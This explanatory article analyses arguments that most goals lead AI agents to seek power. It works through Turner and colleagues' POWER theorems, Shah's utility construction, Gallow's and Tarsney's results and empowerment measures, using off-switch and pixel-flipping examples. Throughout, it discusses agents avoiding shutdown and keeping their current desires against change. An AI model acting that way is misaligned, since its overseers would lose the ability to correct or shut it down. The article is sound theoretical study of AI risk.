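# Counting policies instead of utility functions in claims that most goals lead to power-seeking

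## What is being counted, and why some propose counting policies

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals favor the same intermediate aims, such as survival and resources. A machine built to cure diseases and one built to prove theorems have very different goals, but each will achieve more if nobody switches it off and if it has more computing power. Arguments that advanced AI is dangerous rely heavily on this claim. An agent seeks power when it chooses actions that keep or widen the range of outcomes it can bring about. If most goals would lead a capable agent to do this, developers who fail to give it exactly the goal they intended may well end up with a power-seeker. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the leading statement of the claim from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2012 that some instrumental values help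 "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

Claims that "most" goals or "a wide range" of goals lead to power-seeking are about quantity, but goals are hard to count. Even with two possible outcomes, there are infinitely many ways to assign numbers to them, so nobody can simply count the goals that lead to power-seeking and those that don't to see which group is larger. "Most goals" has a definite meaning only once someone specifies a measure, which is a rule that gives each set of goals a share of the total.

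Some critics object to counting goals. They argue that harm comes from what an agent does, so one should ask how many of the possible ways of behaving involve seeking power. No single paper sets out this proposal. It appears in forum posts, comment threads and a few papers, often in passing, and its proponents do not all propose the same count.

### A robot with an off switch

In a simple example, a wheeled robot issues three commands in sequence. The first either presses its own off switch or leaves the switch alone. The second sends it through the hall or the kitchen, and the third sends it to the charger or the window. The switch cuts power to the wheels and camera but not to the onboard computer, so a robot that has pressed it goes on issuing commands, but they have no effect. Leaving the switch alone is the power-seeking choice here, in the modest sense that it keeps more outcomes possible.

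A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation an agent could face. A policy's full lookup table includes actions for situations the agent never reaches. For example, the table for a robot that leaves the switch alone still has entries for what to command after pressing it. A reduced policy omits those entries, so tables that differ only in unreached situations count as the same reduced policy.

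A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and an agent may be described as maximizing it. Whoever sets up the problem decides what counts as an outcome. A state-based goal depends only on the state of the world, which for this robot means where it ends up: dead by the switch, at the charger or at the window. An observation-history goal depends on the whole sequence of the agent's observations. Reaching the charger through the hall is then a different outcome from reaching it through the kitchen, but after the switch goes down the robot always observes the same darkness. An action-observation-history goal also depends on the robot's commands, so it can assign value to an action apart from its effects. A dead robot commanding "kitchen" and a dead robot commanding "hall" are then different outcomes, even though the room is the same in both cases.

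We can draw a goal at random by giving every outcome its own random number between 0 and 1, each chosen in the same way. Every outcome is then equally likely to get the highest number, so we can find the share of goals that favor leaving the switch alone by counting outcomes.

| Kind of goal | Distinct outcomes | Outcomes with the switch left alone | Share of goals favoring that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
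| State-based | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Observation-history | 5 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Action-observation-history | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |

So most goals favor staying on if goals depend only on states, but only half do if goals may also refer to actions. How we draw the goals matters just as much. If we keep the state-based goals but draw four random numbers for the outcome "dead by the switch" and keep the largest, that outcome has four of the six numbers drawn and ranks highest two times in three. Most goals drawn this way favor being dead by the switch, even though the set of possible goals hasn't changed. The best-known theorems in this area, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, don't rely on a single way of drawing. As Thorstad explains, they cover what holds under most rearrangements of the rewards among the states, but this is also a choice of how to count.

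### Every policy maximizes something

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out another peculiarity of goals that may refer to actions. He was criticizing an argument that starts from results such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. According to the theorem, anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions can be described as maximizing the average, or expected, value of some utility function. Some people concluded that any sufficiently intelligent machine must pursue goals, and would therefore seek survival and resources.

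Shah's reply is a construction that works for any policy whatever. Let h be the history of everything the agent has done and observed so far, and let a be an action it could take next. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

An agent's score is the sum of these values over the steps. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum. An agent that departs from it gets 0 at that step and can't make up the loss later. If the robot's policy is to press the switch, then command "hall", then command "window", a robot that follows it scores 3 out of 3, and one that leaves the switch alone scores 2 at best. The policy is therefore optimal for U, and any agent that behaves differently along the way scores lower.

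The argument does not depend on the policy being sensible. A robot that constantly twitches maximizes a utility function of this kind, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. According to Shah, if the twitching robot breaks down and stops twitching, it must have been maximizing a function that assigned maximum utility to breaking down at exactly that moment.

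The construction needs a fix when a run can end early. If pressing the switch also stopped the computer, a robot whose policy was to press it would collect only 1 point, whereas a robot that disobeyed once and then followed the table would collect 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A reader who had co-written an earlier paper with the same idea pointed this out and supplied the fix, which is to award 0 points at every step after the first departure from the table. Shah, who had been assuming that runs never end, agreed.

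A utility function that gives every outcome the same number also makes every policy a maximizer, but only because all policies tie. Shah's function makes one course of behavior strictly the best. State-based goals cannot always do this. For example, no goal about where the robot ends up can strictly prefer reaching the window through the kitchen to reaching it through the hall.

Several readers answered that everyone had meant goals about the world all along. Shah responded that the theorem accepts either kind of outcome, so the restriction to states is an extra assumption that needs support from facts about what people want to build or how they train it. He did not claim that real systems would twitch. Katja Grace, replying for the research group AI Impacts in 2021, granted that an agent could satisfy the theorems without looking goal-directed, and that people might build one if they tried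 hard. But she suspected that such agents sit in a "perhaps-unlikely-in-nature corner of mindspace" (mindspace is the set of all possible minds). Her objection is fair, because Shah had shown that such agents are possible but not how common they would be.

A claim about frequency requires counting something, however, and the construction makes utility functions awkward to count. Shah's U restates the policy, with an entry for every entry in the lookup table, so learning that an agent maximizes U adds nothing to knowing what the agent does. Many utility functions also share the same best policy. Doubling every number in U, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. Drawing a goal at random and taking its best policy therefore induces a distribution over policies, which depends on how the goals were drawn. Someone who distrusts that distribution has a reason to leave the goals out and ask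 about policies directly.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of a space of possible minds predates this dispute. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) warned that "artificial intelligence" covers a vastly larger range of designs than "human" does, and that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He called it "a trick question" to ask what "AIs" will do, because the question treats them as a natural class. Yudkowsky was not counting anything there, but once people imagine such a space, it is natural to wonder what a typical member of it would do.

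An answer came around the turn of 2018 in *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post that LessWrong's *Mind Space* index lists under the pseudonym zulupineapple. The post accepts that, for most utility functions, a machine that really maximized one would show instrumental convergence, but it denies that most minds are maximizers in that sense. Perhaps every agent has some utility function that fits it, but that function merely encodes the agent's own decision procedure and is no simpler than the agent, so no simple conclusion follows from its existence. The post claims that most minds in mindspace do nothing even remotely useful, and that few would gather resources or guard their own survival. Even a mind picked out for running a factory would probably do no more than the job required.

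How rare power-seekers are depends on the distribution from which programs are drawn, just as it did with the robot. A commenter immediately objected that without a stated distribution, talk of a "random program" means almost nothing, because for any claim about such programs one can construct a distribution that makes it true. Zulupineapple doubted that the choice mattered, except in convoluted cases, but suggested weighting all Turing machines (idealized computer programs) by their length, discarding those that fail some fairly simple test, such as classifying a given set of cat pictures, and drawing from the rest. This improves on the original post by specifying a distribution, but it does not establish that power-seekers are rare under that distribution. Zulupineapple also admitted to having verified none of the claims about what mindspace contains.

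The measure also applies to programs, which are different from policies. Countless programs can carry out the same policy, and weighting programs by length favors policies that have short programs. Counting policies written out as tables gives each policy the same weight.

Manheim (2024), in *Most Minds are Irrational*, similarly suggests that only a measure-zero subset of possible minds meets the basic requirements for a rational agent. A measure-zero subset makes up a zero share of the whole but can still have members, as a single point does on a line. Manheim concedes that the terms are not well defined. The claim is also about rationality rather than power, and a mind could be very good at acquiring resources without being perfectly consistent.

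Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, reached a similar position out of dissatisfaction with utility functions. In a comment thread, he said that whether "most" of them lead to convergent aims depends a lot on how one quantifies over them, and that even a very simple agent, if it acts partly at random, fits only an enormously complicated utility function. Another participant suggested adding labels such as "this action was generated randomly" to the description of the world and letting the utility function depend on them, which would make it about as simple as the process that produced the behavior. Ngo replied that an agent might follow moral rules or choose its actions in alphabetical order, so the labels would have to be able to describe every cognitive algorithm an agent could run. At that point, he thought, it is better to admit that the utility function has broken down as an abstraction.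 He wanted to reason about cognitive algorithms directly, as one would reason about a collection of Python programs.

Ngo did not propose a measure over algorithms, and his complaint does not show that power-seeking algorithms would be scarce. His algorithms and zulupineapple's programs each fix a policy, because each determines what the agent does in every situation. Counting policies keeps this information about what the agent does but discards how it arrives at its choices.

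### Three questions in one sentence

"Most agents would seek power" can be a claim about policies, about goals or about the agents that people actually build. Calculating the share of policies that seek power requires only a measure over policies. Calculating the share of goals that favor power-seeking policies requires a measure over goals and the assumption that each goal is paired with its best policy. The danger depends on what share of the agents that people actually build will seek power, which is a question of fact about engineering, training and commerce.

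Bostrom's sentence combines the last two, which Thorstad separates. Goal Realization is his name for the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is his name for the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. He notes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

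Thorstad directs this at people who count goals, but people who count policies or minds must also connect their counts to the AIs that get built. One reader asked zulupineapple what a random program has to do with AI alignment, given that any AI created in the real world will certainly not be random. In the robot example, suppose a manufacturer tests a thousand candidates and ships only those that reach the charger. Every robot it ships will have left its switch alone during the test, no matter how rare that choice was among the possible policies or what share of goals would have favored it.

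## How the standard results count goals

The best-known theorems on power-seeking come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in many simple environments, most goals favor keeping options open and staying switched on. Some researchers had dismissed the worry about power-seeking machines as a projection of human drives onto software, but these theorems are based on the structure of the problems an agent faces. The result depends on how Turner and colleagues define "power" and, even more, "most".

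### Power as achievable reward

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It has finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent knows its current state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine how likely each next state is. Goals are state-based, meaning that each is a reward function R that assigns a number to every state. The agent collects R(s) each time it is in state s, and it multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

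Let V*(s) be the highest expected total of discounted reward that any policy achieves from state s. A policy that achieves this total from every state is optimal. Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average over reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E stands for the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward for being in s, whatever it does next. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front rescales them to add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards the agent could get from the next step onward if it acted optimally for whatever goal it had.

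Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A robot that has pressed its off switch stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A robot in the hall can go to the charger or the window and stay there, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. Turner and colleagues also work out an intermediate case, in which an agent can stay put or visit one neighboring state but must return on the next step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because it can collect a higher reward from the neighbor only every other step.

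The ranking of states by POWER can change with the distribution over goals. If every goal in the distribution rewards only being switched off, the state in which the robot is off has as much POWER as any state could have. Turner and colleagues point this out. The formula alone cannot show that staying on brings more power, so they needed a comparison that does not depend on one chosen distribution.

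### Counting the rearrangements of a goal

The standard results compare each reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same numbers to the same states in every possible order. State s is at least as powerful as state s′ "for most reward functions" if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements give s more POWER than s′ as give it less. The same kind of count determines which of two actions is optimal more often. The formal definition also covers rearrangements of a whole distribution of reward functions, with a single reward function as a special case.

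Suppose the robot's goal assigns 10 to being dead by the switch, 6 to the charger and 2 to the window. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the three outcomes.

| Dead by the switch | Charger | Window | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | Press the switch |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | Press the switch |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | Leave it alone |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | Leave it alone |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | Leave it alone |
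| 2 | 6 | 10 | Leave it alone |

Four of the six goals favor leaving the switch alone and two favor pressing it, and any three different numbers would give the same result. Swapping the switch's number with the charger's shows why. The swap turns 10, 6, 2 into 6, 10, 2, so a robot that did best by shutting down now does best at the charger. It also turns 10, 2, 6 into 2, 10, 6. Each goal that favors pressing the switch therefore has a partner that favors leaving it alone, and no two share a partner. But the swap doesn't always turn a goal that favors leaving the switch alone into one that favors pressing it. For example, it turns 6, 2, 10 into 2, 6, 10, and the window is best in both cases.

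Turner and colleagues prove their general theorems by pairing goals in this way. Suppose that swapping certain states turns every course of events available after action a′ into one available after action a. Then, provided the agent has no other route to the states involved, a is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as a′, at any discount rate. Few environments are this symmetrical, but a looser condition is enough for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, because that average depends only on where they settle. If such an agent could settle in several states, then for any one of them, most reward functions lead it to settle elsewhere. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can end up at the "game over" screen or turn around and keep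 thousands of other long-run outcomes available. Turning around is best for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

The theorem about average reward covers only where agents end up. A robot with no reason to stay in the middle of a room forever may still pass through it. Seeking POWER can even be a detour for most reward functions, and Turner and colleagues construct an environment where it is. POWER is an average over goals, so a few goals with very large gains can raise it, whereas every goal counts equally in determining which action is optimal for most goals.

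A single exchange guarantees only that at least half of the rearrangements favor power-seeking, counting ties as favorable. The robot has a second exchange, between the switch and the window, which gives every switch-pressing goal another partner and raises the guaranteed share to two thirds. Turner and colleagues left open whether a million exchanges would guarantee a stronger tendency than one, and Turner later showed that they would. If n different exchanges each swap the only outcome of one action with a different outcome of another, at least n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements favor the action with more outcomes, again counting ties as favorable.

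### The pixel-flipping agent

Turner used this rule to extend the argument beyond Markov decision processes. In the example, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and nothing it does afterward affects what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control of the image to the end. The question is which first move is better for most goals.

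The first case is observation-history goals with an image of 100 by 100 pixels. After flipping pixel 2, the agent has 49 flips left and can choose any of the 10,000 pixels each time. There are 10,000^49 = 10^196 possible sequences of flips, and each produces a different history because every flip is visible. Flipping pixel 1 leads to a single history, in which the agent dies. That history can be swapped with any of the 10^196 others, so for every observation-history goal, at least 10^196/(10^196 + 1) of its rearrangements favor pixel 2 or are indifferent. Turner calls this strong convergence.

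For state-based goals, Turner shrinks the image to 2 by 2 pixels and has the agent remain in its final state forever, maximizing average reward, so only the last image and whether the agent is alive matter. Turner counts 16 possible final images for a surviving agent, one for each pattern of four pixels, and gives the share as 16/17. That count is too high because the agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step. After 50 flips it can only have changed an even number of pixels, so it can reach only 8 of the 16 patterns. The correct share is 8/9, unless the agent can also do nothing. Turner's comparison still holds, because observation-history goals for the same small image distinguish 4^49, or about 3.2 × 10^29, histories after pixel 2.

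The tendency disappears when goals are defined over action-observation histories. A dead agent still chooses among four pixels at each of the remaining 49 steps, and these goals can assign a different value to every sequence of useless commands. Both first moves therefore lead to 4^49 outcomes. Each history that begins with pixel 1 can be paired with the history that begins with pixel 2 and continues with the same commands. Swapping the values within every pair turns a goal that favors dying into one that favors surviving, and vice versa, so the two groups of goals are exactly equal in size. The robot example has the same symmetry, since "press, hall, window" can be paired with "leave alone, hall, window", and likewise for the other three pairs.

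| Kind of goal, 2-by-2 image | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Share favoring pixel 2 over pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation-history | 1 | 4^49 | 4^49/(4^49 + 1) |
| State-based | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Action-observation-history | 4^49 | 4^49 | 1/2 |

Turner describes convergence for state-based goals as moderate, but that is because the image is tiny. With 10,000 pixels, an agent that starts with pixel 2 can reach roughly 10^133 final images. This is far fewer than the 10^196 histories, but the share of state-based goals that favor survival is still practically 1.

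"No convergence" means only that no first move has an advantage over any other. In the large image, only one of the 10,000 first moves is fatal, so all but one in 10,000 action-observation-history goals still favor a first move that the agent survives, the same survival rate as if it picked its first pixel at random.

The swap argument assumes a deterministic environment. Turner expected nothing interesting to appear in stochastic environments either, but did not prove it.

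Chess programmers have seen something like the strong result in practice. When programs score positions at random, those that search more deeply beat those that search less deeply. The highest random score is more likely to be on a branch with many continuations, so deeper search leads the program toward positions where its pieces can move freely, which is an advantage in chess.

### From shares to probabilities

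All these figures are shares of the variants of a goal. Treating 8/9 as the chance that an agent will avoid death requires assuming that every rearrangement of its goal was equally likely to begin with. Drawing each outcome's value independently from a uniform distribution satisfies this condition, as does any other distribution that treats outcomes symmetrically. The earlier scheme that drew four numbers for "dead by the switch" and kept the largest does not satisfy it. Turner and colleagues note that their vote gives each rearrangement equal weight, although some may be likelier in reality because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

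A preference for simple goals breaks the symmetry too. Shah suggested that the results would still hold, because a rearranged goal can be described as the original plus a short instruction to rearrange it. Another reader replied that the instruction must also specify which rearrangement. Picking one out of 1,024 takes 10 extra bits, and under the usual weighting each bit halves a goal's probability, so 1,024 power-seeking variants together have no more probability than the single goal they came from. The instruction might also have to describe the whole environment. Shah withdrew the argument but still expected similar results to hold in practice. The exchange showed only that the theorem does not determine whether simple goals mostly favor or oppose power-seeking.

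Thorstad objects that little about behavior follows from the count, because an agent maximizes the values it has, not a rearrangement of them. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, no matter how many variants of its values would have kept it running. He thinks the most natural reading is that such an agent was lucky, since slightly different training could easily have given it rearranged values. That is a claim about training, which the theorems do not address. He also argues that the count is easy to manipulate, since replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, would reverse it.

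The theorems also assume optimal behavior. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaces this with the weaker assumption that the decision process is retargetable. Turner has since rejected the view that trained systems are optimal policies for their reward functions.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts from an explicit probability distribution over desires. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown to us, and represents them by assigning a random number to each way the world might turn out. The numbers are independent of one another, and each has the same expected value and is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it. The ways the world might turn out include the agent's own choices, because a real agent may care about its actions as well as their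 results. For example, an agent that most wants to calculate digits of π may not want to stop calculating to seize the world's resources.

With desires drawn this way, any two acts in a one-off decision are equally likely to be the better one. Differences appear once there are three or more acts. If the random values also all follow the same bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain outcome has that outcome's value, while an act with several possible outcomes has an average of their values, which is less often extreme. The certain act is therefore more often the best available and also more often the worst. The effect can be mild. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 percent of being chosen. With n acts, none has a chance below 1/2^(n−1), so each of three acts has at least a 25 percent chance.

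Gallow does find that agents tend to keep their options open when they make a sequence of choices. Suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. With five prizes, four of the five possible plans begin by waiting, so an agent with random desires waits on the first day with probability 4/5. The probability is the same whether the agent commits to a complete plan in advance or predicts its own later choices and works backward. In the second case, it compares the random value it assigns to today's prize with the largest of the four values it assigns to the later ones.

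This result differs from the pixel example, where goals that could refer to actions showed no tendency at all, because taking a prize ends the game. The agent then stops choosing, so it has no further sequences of actions to value. In the pixel example, the agent keeps issuing commands even after it dies, so its two subtrees are the same size.

Gallow denies that a tendency toward more choices is a tendency toward survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably play. The example is a good reason not to equate having options with staying alive. It is less of a problem for Turner and colleagues, because their theorems are about options, and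 they infer that agents avoid shutdown only where shutdown removes the other options.

The remaining tendency is toward keeping one's current desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two outcomes, as judged by those desires, while changing them gives it only one possible outcome. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute the general principle behind this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

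Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence will probably end in catastrophe. Critics of a draft objected to the setup. One pointed out that even if either of any two complete plans is equally likely to be the better one, nearly all the best plans could still begin with the same step, such as improving one's technology, and that instrumental convergence is about such shared steps. Gallow replied in *Instrumental Convergence?* that more plans do pass through a choice that opens up further choices, but that these plans also leave more to chance, and said it was unclear which tendency would be stronger. Another critic thought it unrealistic to value similar worlds independently. Gallow answered objections to the distribution by asking what the critics would put in its place. The question is fair, but in asking it Gallow concedes that the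 conclusions depend on a choice that ignorance of the agent's desires does not settle.

### Tarsney's incomplete ranking

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to assume less. Values need not be independent or uniform, but every rearrangement of a utility function must be as likely as the original, no region of possible utility functions can have zero probability, and the agent must almost certainly not be indifferent between all outcomes. A tendency is weakly convergent if, for every distribution that meets these conditions, an agent choosing between two options is at least as likely to take the option the tendency favors as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to take the favored option, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1.

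Power here is the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Tarsney considers several ways one position can offer a wider range than another.

| The more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Absolute |
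| A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabeled, and more | Weak |
| A relabeled copy, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Strict |

Survival fits the first row if we idealize a little. A dead agent has one lottery left, and a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information fits a weaker version of that row, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither position offers everything the other does.

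Relabeling outcomes allows more comparisons but weakens the guarantee. Suppose one option is a lottery that gives outcomes A, B and C with chances 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between two lotteries, one with chances 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with chances 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels A and B, the second option contains the first option's lottery and an extra one. But an agent takes the first option if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A, so a random agent is equally likely to take either. The extra lottery helps only agents who would have chosen the second option without it.

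Tarsney then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are three outcomes. Option X lets the agent rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2. Option Y lets it raise one outcome to probability 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An easy-to-please agent, which values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, expects 1 from X and 4/5 from Y. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, expects 1/2 from X and 3/5 from Y. A distribution over agents can treat all outcomes alike and still consist almost entirely of either type, so symmetry alone cannot determine which option a random agent will probably choose. If the agent's values for the outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed, it prefers X with probability 2/3.

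The gap matters less when an agent could gain absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goal, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to be more predictive for an AI with a good chance of overwhelming control than for an AI with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things it may want.

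Tarsney leaves open what happens if agents also care about their own actions. An agent might dislike seizing power for its own sake, which would rule out absolute convergence. But under complete ignorance it is just as likely to like seizing power, so Tarsney suggests that a weaker tendency may survive. That is plausible if the agent's preferences about its actions are added to a goal about outcomes. If its goal can assign an unrelated value to every complete sequence of actions, the tendency can disappear, as the pixel example shows.

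## What share of policies seek power

To count power-seeking policies, we need a test for whether a given policy seeks power. POWER doesn't work as that test because it is an average over goals. Someone who counts policies to avoid choosing a measure over goals would still have to choose one to define power. Turner and colleagues also define power-seeking only as a comparison between actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average. This ranks the actions available in a state but doesn't classify policies as power-seeking or not.

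### Measuring power without goals

The simplest alternative is to count the outcomes an agent can still reach. Economists have studied this idea as a measure of freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) considered three conditions for comparing sets of options: all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, having two options offers more freedom than having only one of them, and adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more. They proved that anyone who accepts all three must rank sets by the number of options in them, which they call a "naive principle". Under this ranking, an option counts in full even if it is almost identical to one the agent already has, so the result depends on which outcomes are treated as distinct.

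*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) uses a similar count to discourage irreversible damage. In one example, an agent can break either of two vases, so the world has four possible states. While both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one, it can reach only the current state and the one in which both are broken. It has lost access to half of the states, so its penalty is 1/2. The calculation doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so it could also measure lost power.

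A plain count goes wrong when chance picks the outcome. Imagine a machine whose only button lights one of eight lamps at random. Eight outcomes are reachable, but the person at the button has no say in which one occurs. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that deals with such cases. They were looking for a single quantity that any animal or robot could usefully try to increase, and one of their models was the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players learned to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them. The number of available actions is not enough in general, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated an agent's actions as a signal that passes through the world to the agent's own sensors, and asked how much information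 could get through:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S is the sensor reading after the last of them. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which is the average number of bits the reading gives about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. The lamp machine has zero empowerment because no one can tell from the lit lamp what the person did. A machine with eight buttons, each wired to its own lamp, has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment.

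Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that the random choice of actions that achieves the maximum in the definition of empowerment differs from how an empowerment-seeking agent behaves. Empowerment is a score for situations, so applying it to a policy requires looking at the situations the policy leads to. In a deterministic world, the score is the logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can bring about, so it ranks situations in the same order as a count of outcomes.

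Empowerment, which ignores goals, can rate useless options above useful ones. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) illustrate this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* with two interfaces that a robot might offer a person. One is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person wants. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits. The other interface lets the person achieve any one of four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which gives only 13 possible courses, or about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is therefore much higher for the useless board. They also compared empowerment with a score based on the chances of achieving each goal, using 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, which rules out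 useless switches. Even there, the rank correlation between the two averaged only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Turner and colleagues raise two further difficulties with empowerment. First, it requires a choice of n, and in one of their examples a state's score keeps alternating between odd and even n. Second, it uses only the final reading, so it doesn't measure control along the way. An agent that can choose its midpoint and endpoint independently may score no higher than one whose choice of midpoint limits its choice of endpoint. Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed for using the whole sequence of readings instead of only the last one, which fixes the second problem.

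Neither counting outcomes nor measuring empowerment takes account of whether the agent could find the right actions. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues make this precise with an agent that has an astronomically large set of actions. If it goes left, half of its actions lead to one outcome and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a third outcome, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. Going right offers more outcomes, but an agent that is still learning how its world works would in practice have more choice on the left. They suggest replacing the best possible policy in the POWER formula with the best one the agent knows about.

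These disputes matter less when an agent is choosing between continuing and stopping permanently. A stopped agent has only one possible future and no empowerment, so stopping gives up power whether power is measured by counting outcomes or by empowerment.

### One step or a whole course

A policy may keep its power at one step and give it up at the next. A robot that leaves its off switch alone on Monday and presses it on Tuesday has made one power-preserving choice, but it would cause little concern. Arguments that AI could take control from people depend on agents continuing to keep or gain power for a long time and, as Thorstad stresses, seeking a great deal of it.

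Looking at a single step can also mislead in the other direction. Turner and colleagues built an environment to show that POWER can be a detour. Going north leads to a state from which the agent can reach three final states, while going northeast leads to one from which it can reach only two of those three. For random rewards, north has a POWER of 3/4 and northeast has 2/3. Yet north is the better move for only a third of goals, because only an agent that likes the third final state best benefits from the extra option.

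There are at least two shares to calculate: the share of policies that don't stop at the first opportunity, and the share that never stop. These shares can differ greatly.

### Ten chances to stop

The following example is not from the literature, but it can be worked out by counting alone. An agent acts for ten steps. At each step it can stop for good, go left or go right, and it sees which of these happened. After stopping, it still issues one of the three commands at every remaining step, but the commands have no effect and it sees only darkness.

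A lookup-table policy needs an entry for every series of commands the agent could already have issued. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁹ = 29,524 such series, so the number of possible tables is 3^29,524, which has 14,087 digits. Picking a table at random is the same as filling in each entry at random, so a third of the tables stop at the first step, 5/9 have stopped by the end of the second, and only (2/3)^10, or 1.7 percent, run to the end.

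The next case is goals about action-observation histories, where each complete history has its own independent random utility. The agent can issue 3^10 = 59,049 command sequences. Each produces a different history, so each is equally likely to be the best. Of these sequences, 19,683 begin by stopping, again one in three, and 1,024 never stop, again 1.7 percent.

Counting reduced policies gives very different shares, because a stopped agent has no choices left, only commands that do nothing. One reduced policy stops at the first step, two stop at the second (after going left or right), four stop at the third, and so on up to 512 at the tenth. Another 1,024 never stop. Of the 2,047 in total, almost exactly half run to the end and only one stops at once. If we treated the useless commands as choices, there would be 59,049 reduced policies, and the shares would go back to 1.7 percent running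 to the end and one in three stopping at once.

Picking goals about observation histories at random gives the same result as counting reduced policies. Everything looks the same to the agent after it stops, so it can bring about exactly 2,047 observation histories, and each is equally likely to be the one it prefers most.

Finally, suppose the agent cares only about its state at the end, which is stopped, left or right, and that each state has an independent random reward. With probability 2/3, one of the two running states is best, so the agent runs to the end. Otherwise it wants to end up stopped and doesn't care when it stops. Tarsney defines a random agent as one that chooses with equal probability among equally good options. When "stopped" is its favorite state, such an agent stops at the first step with probability 1/3, so the overall probability that it stops at the first step is 1/9.

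| What gets equal weight | Number | Stop at once | Run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table policies | 3^29,524 | 33.3% | 1.7% |
| Best action-observation history | 59,049 | 33.3% | 1.7% |
| Reduced policies | 2,047 | 0.05% | 50.0% |
| Best observation history | 2,047 | 0.05% | 50.0% |
| Best final state | 3 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

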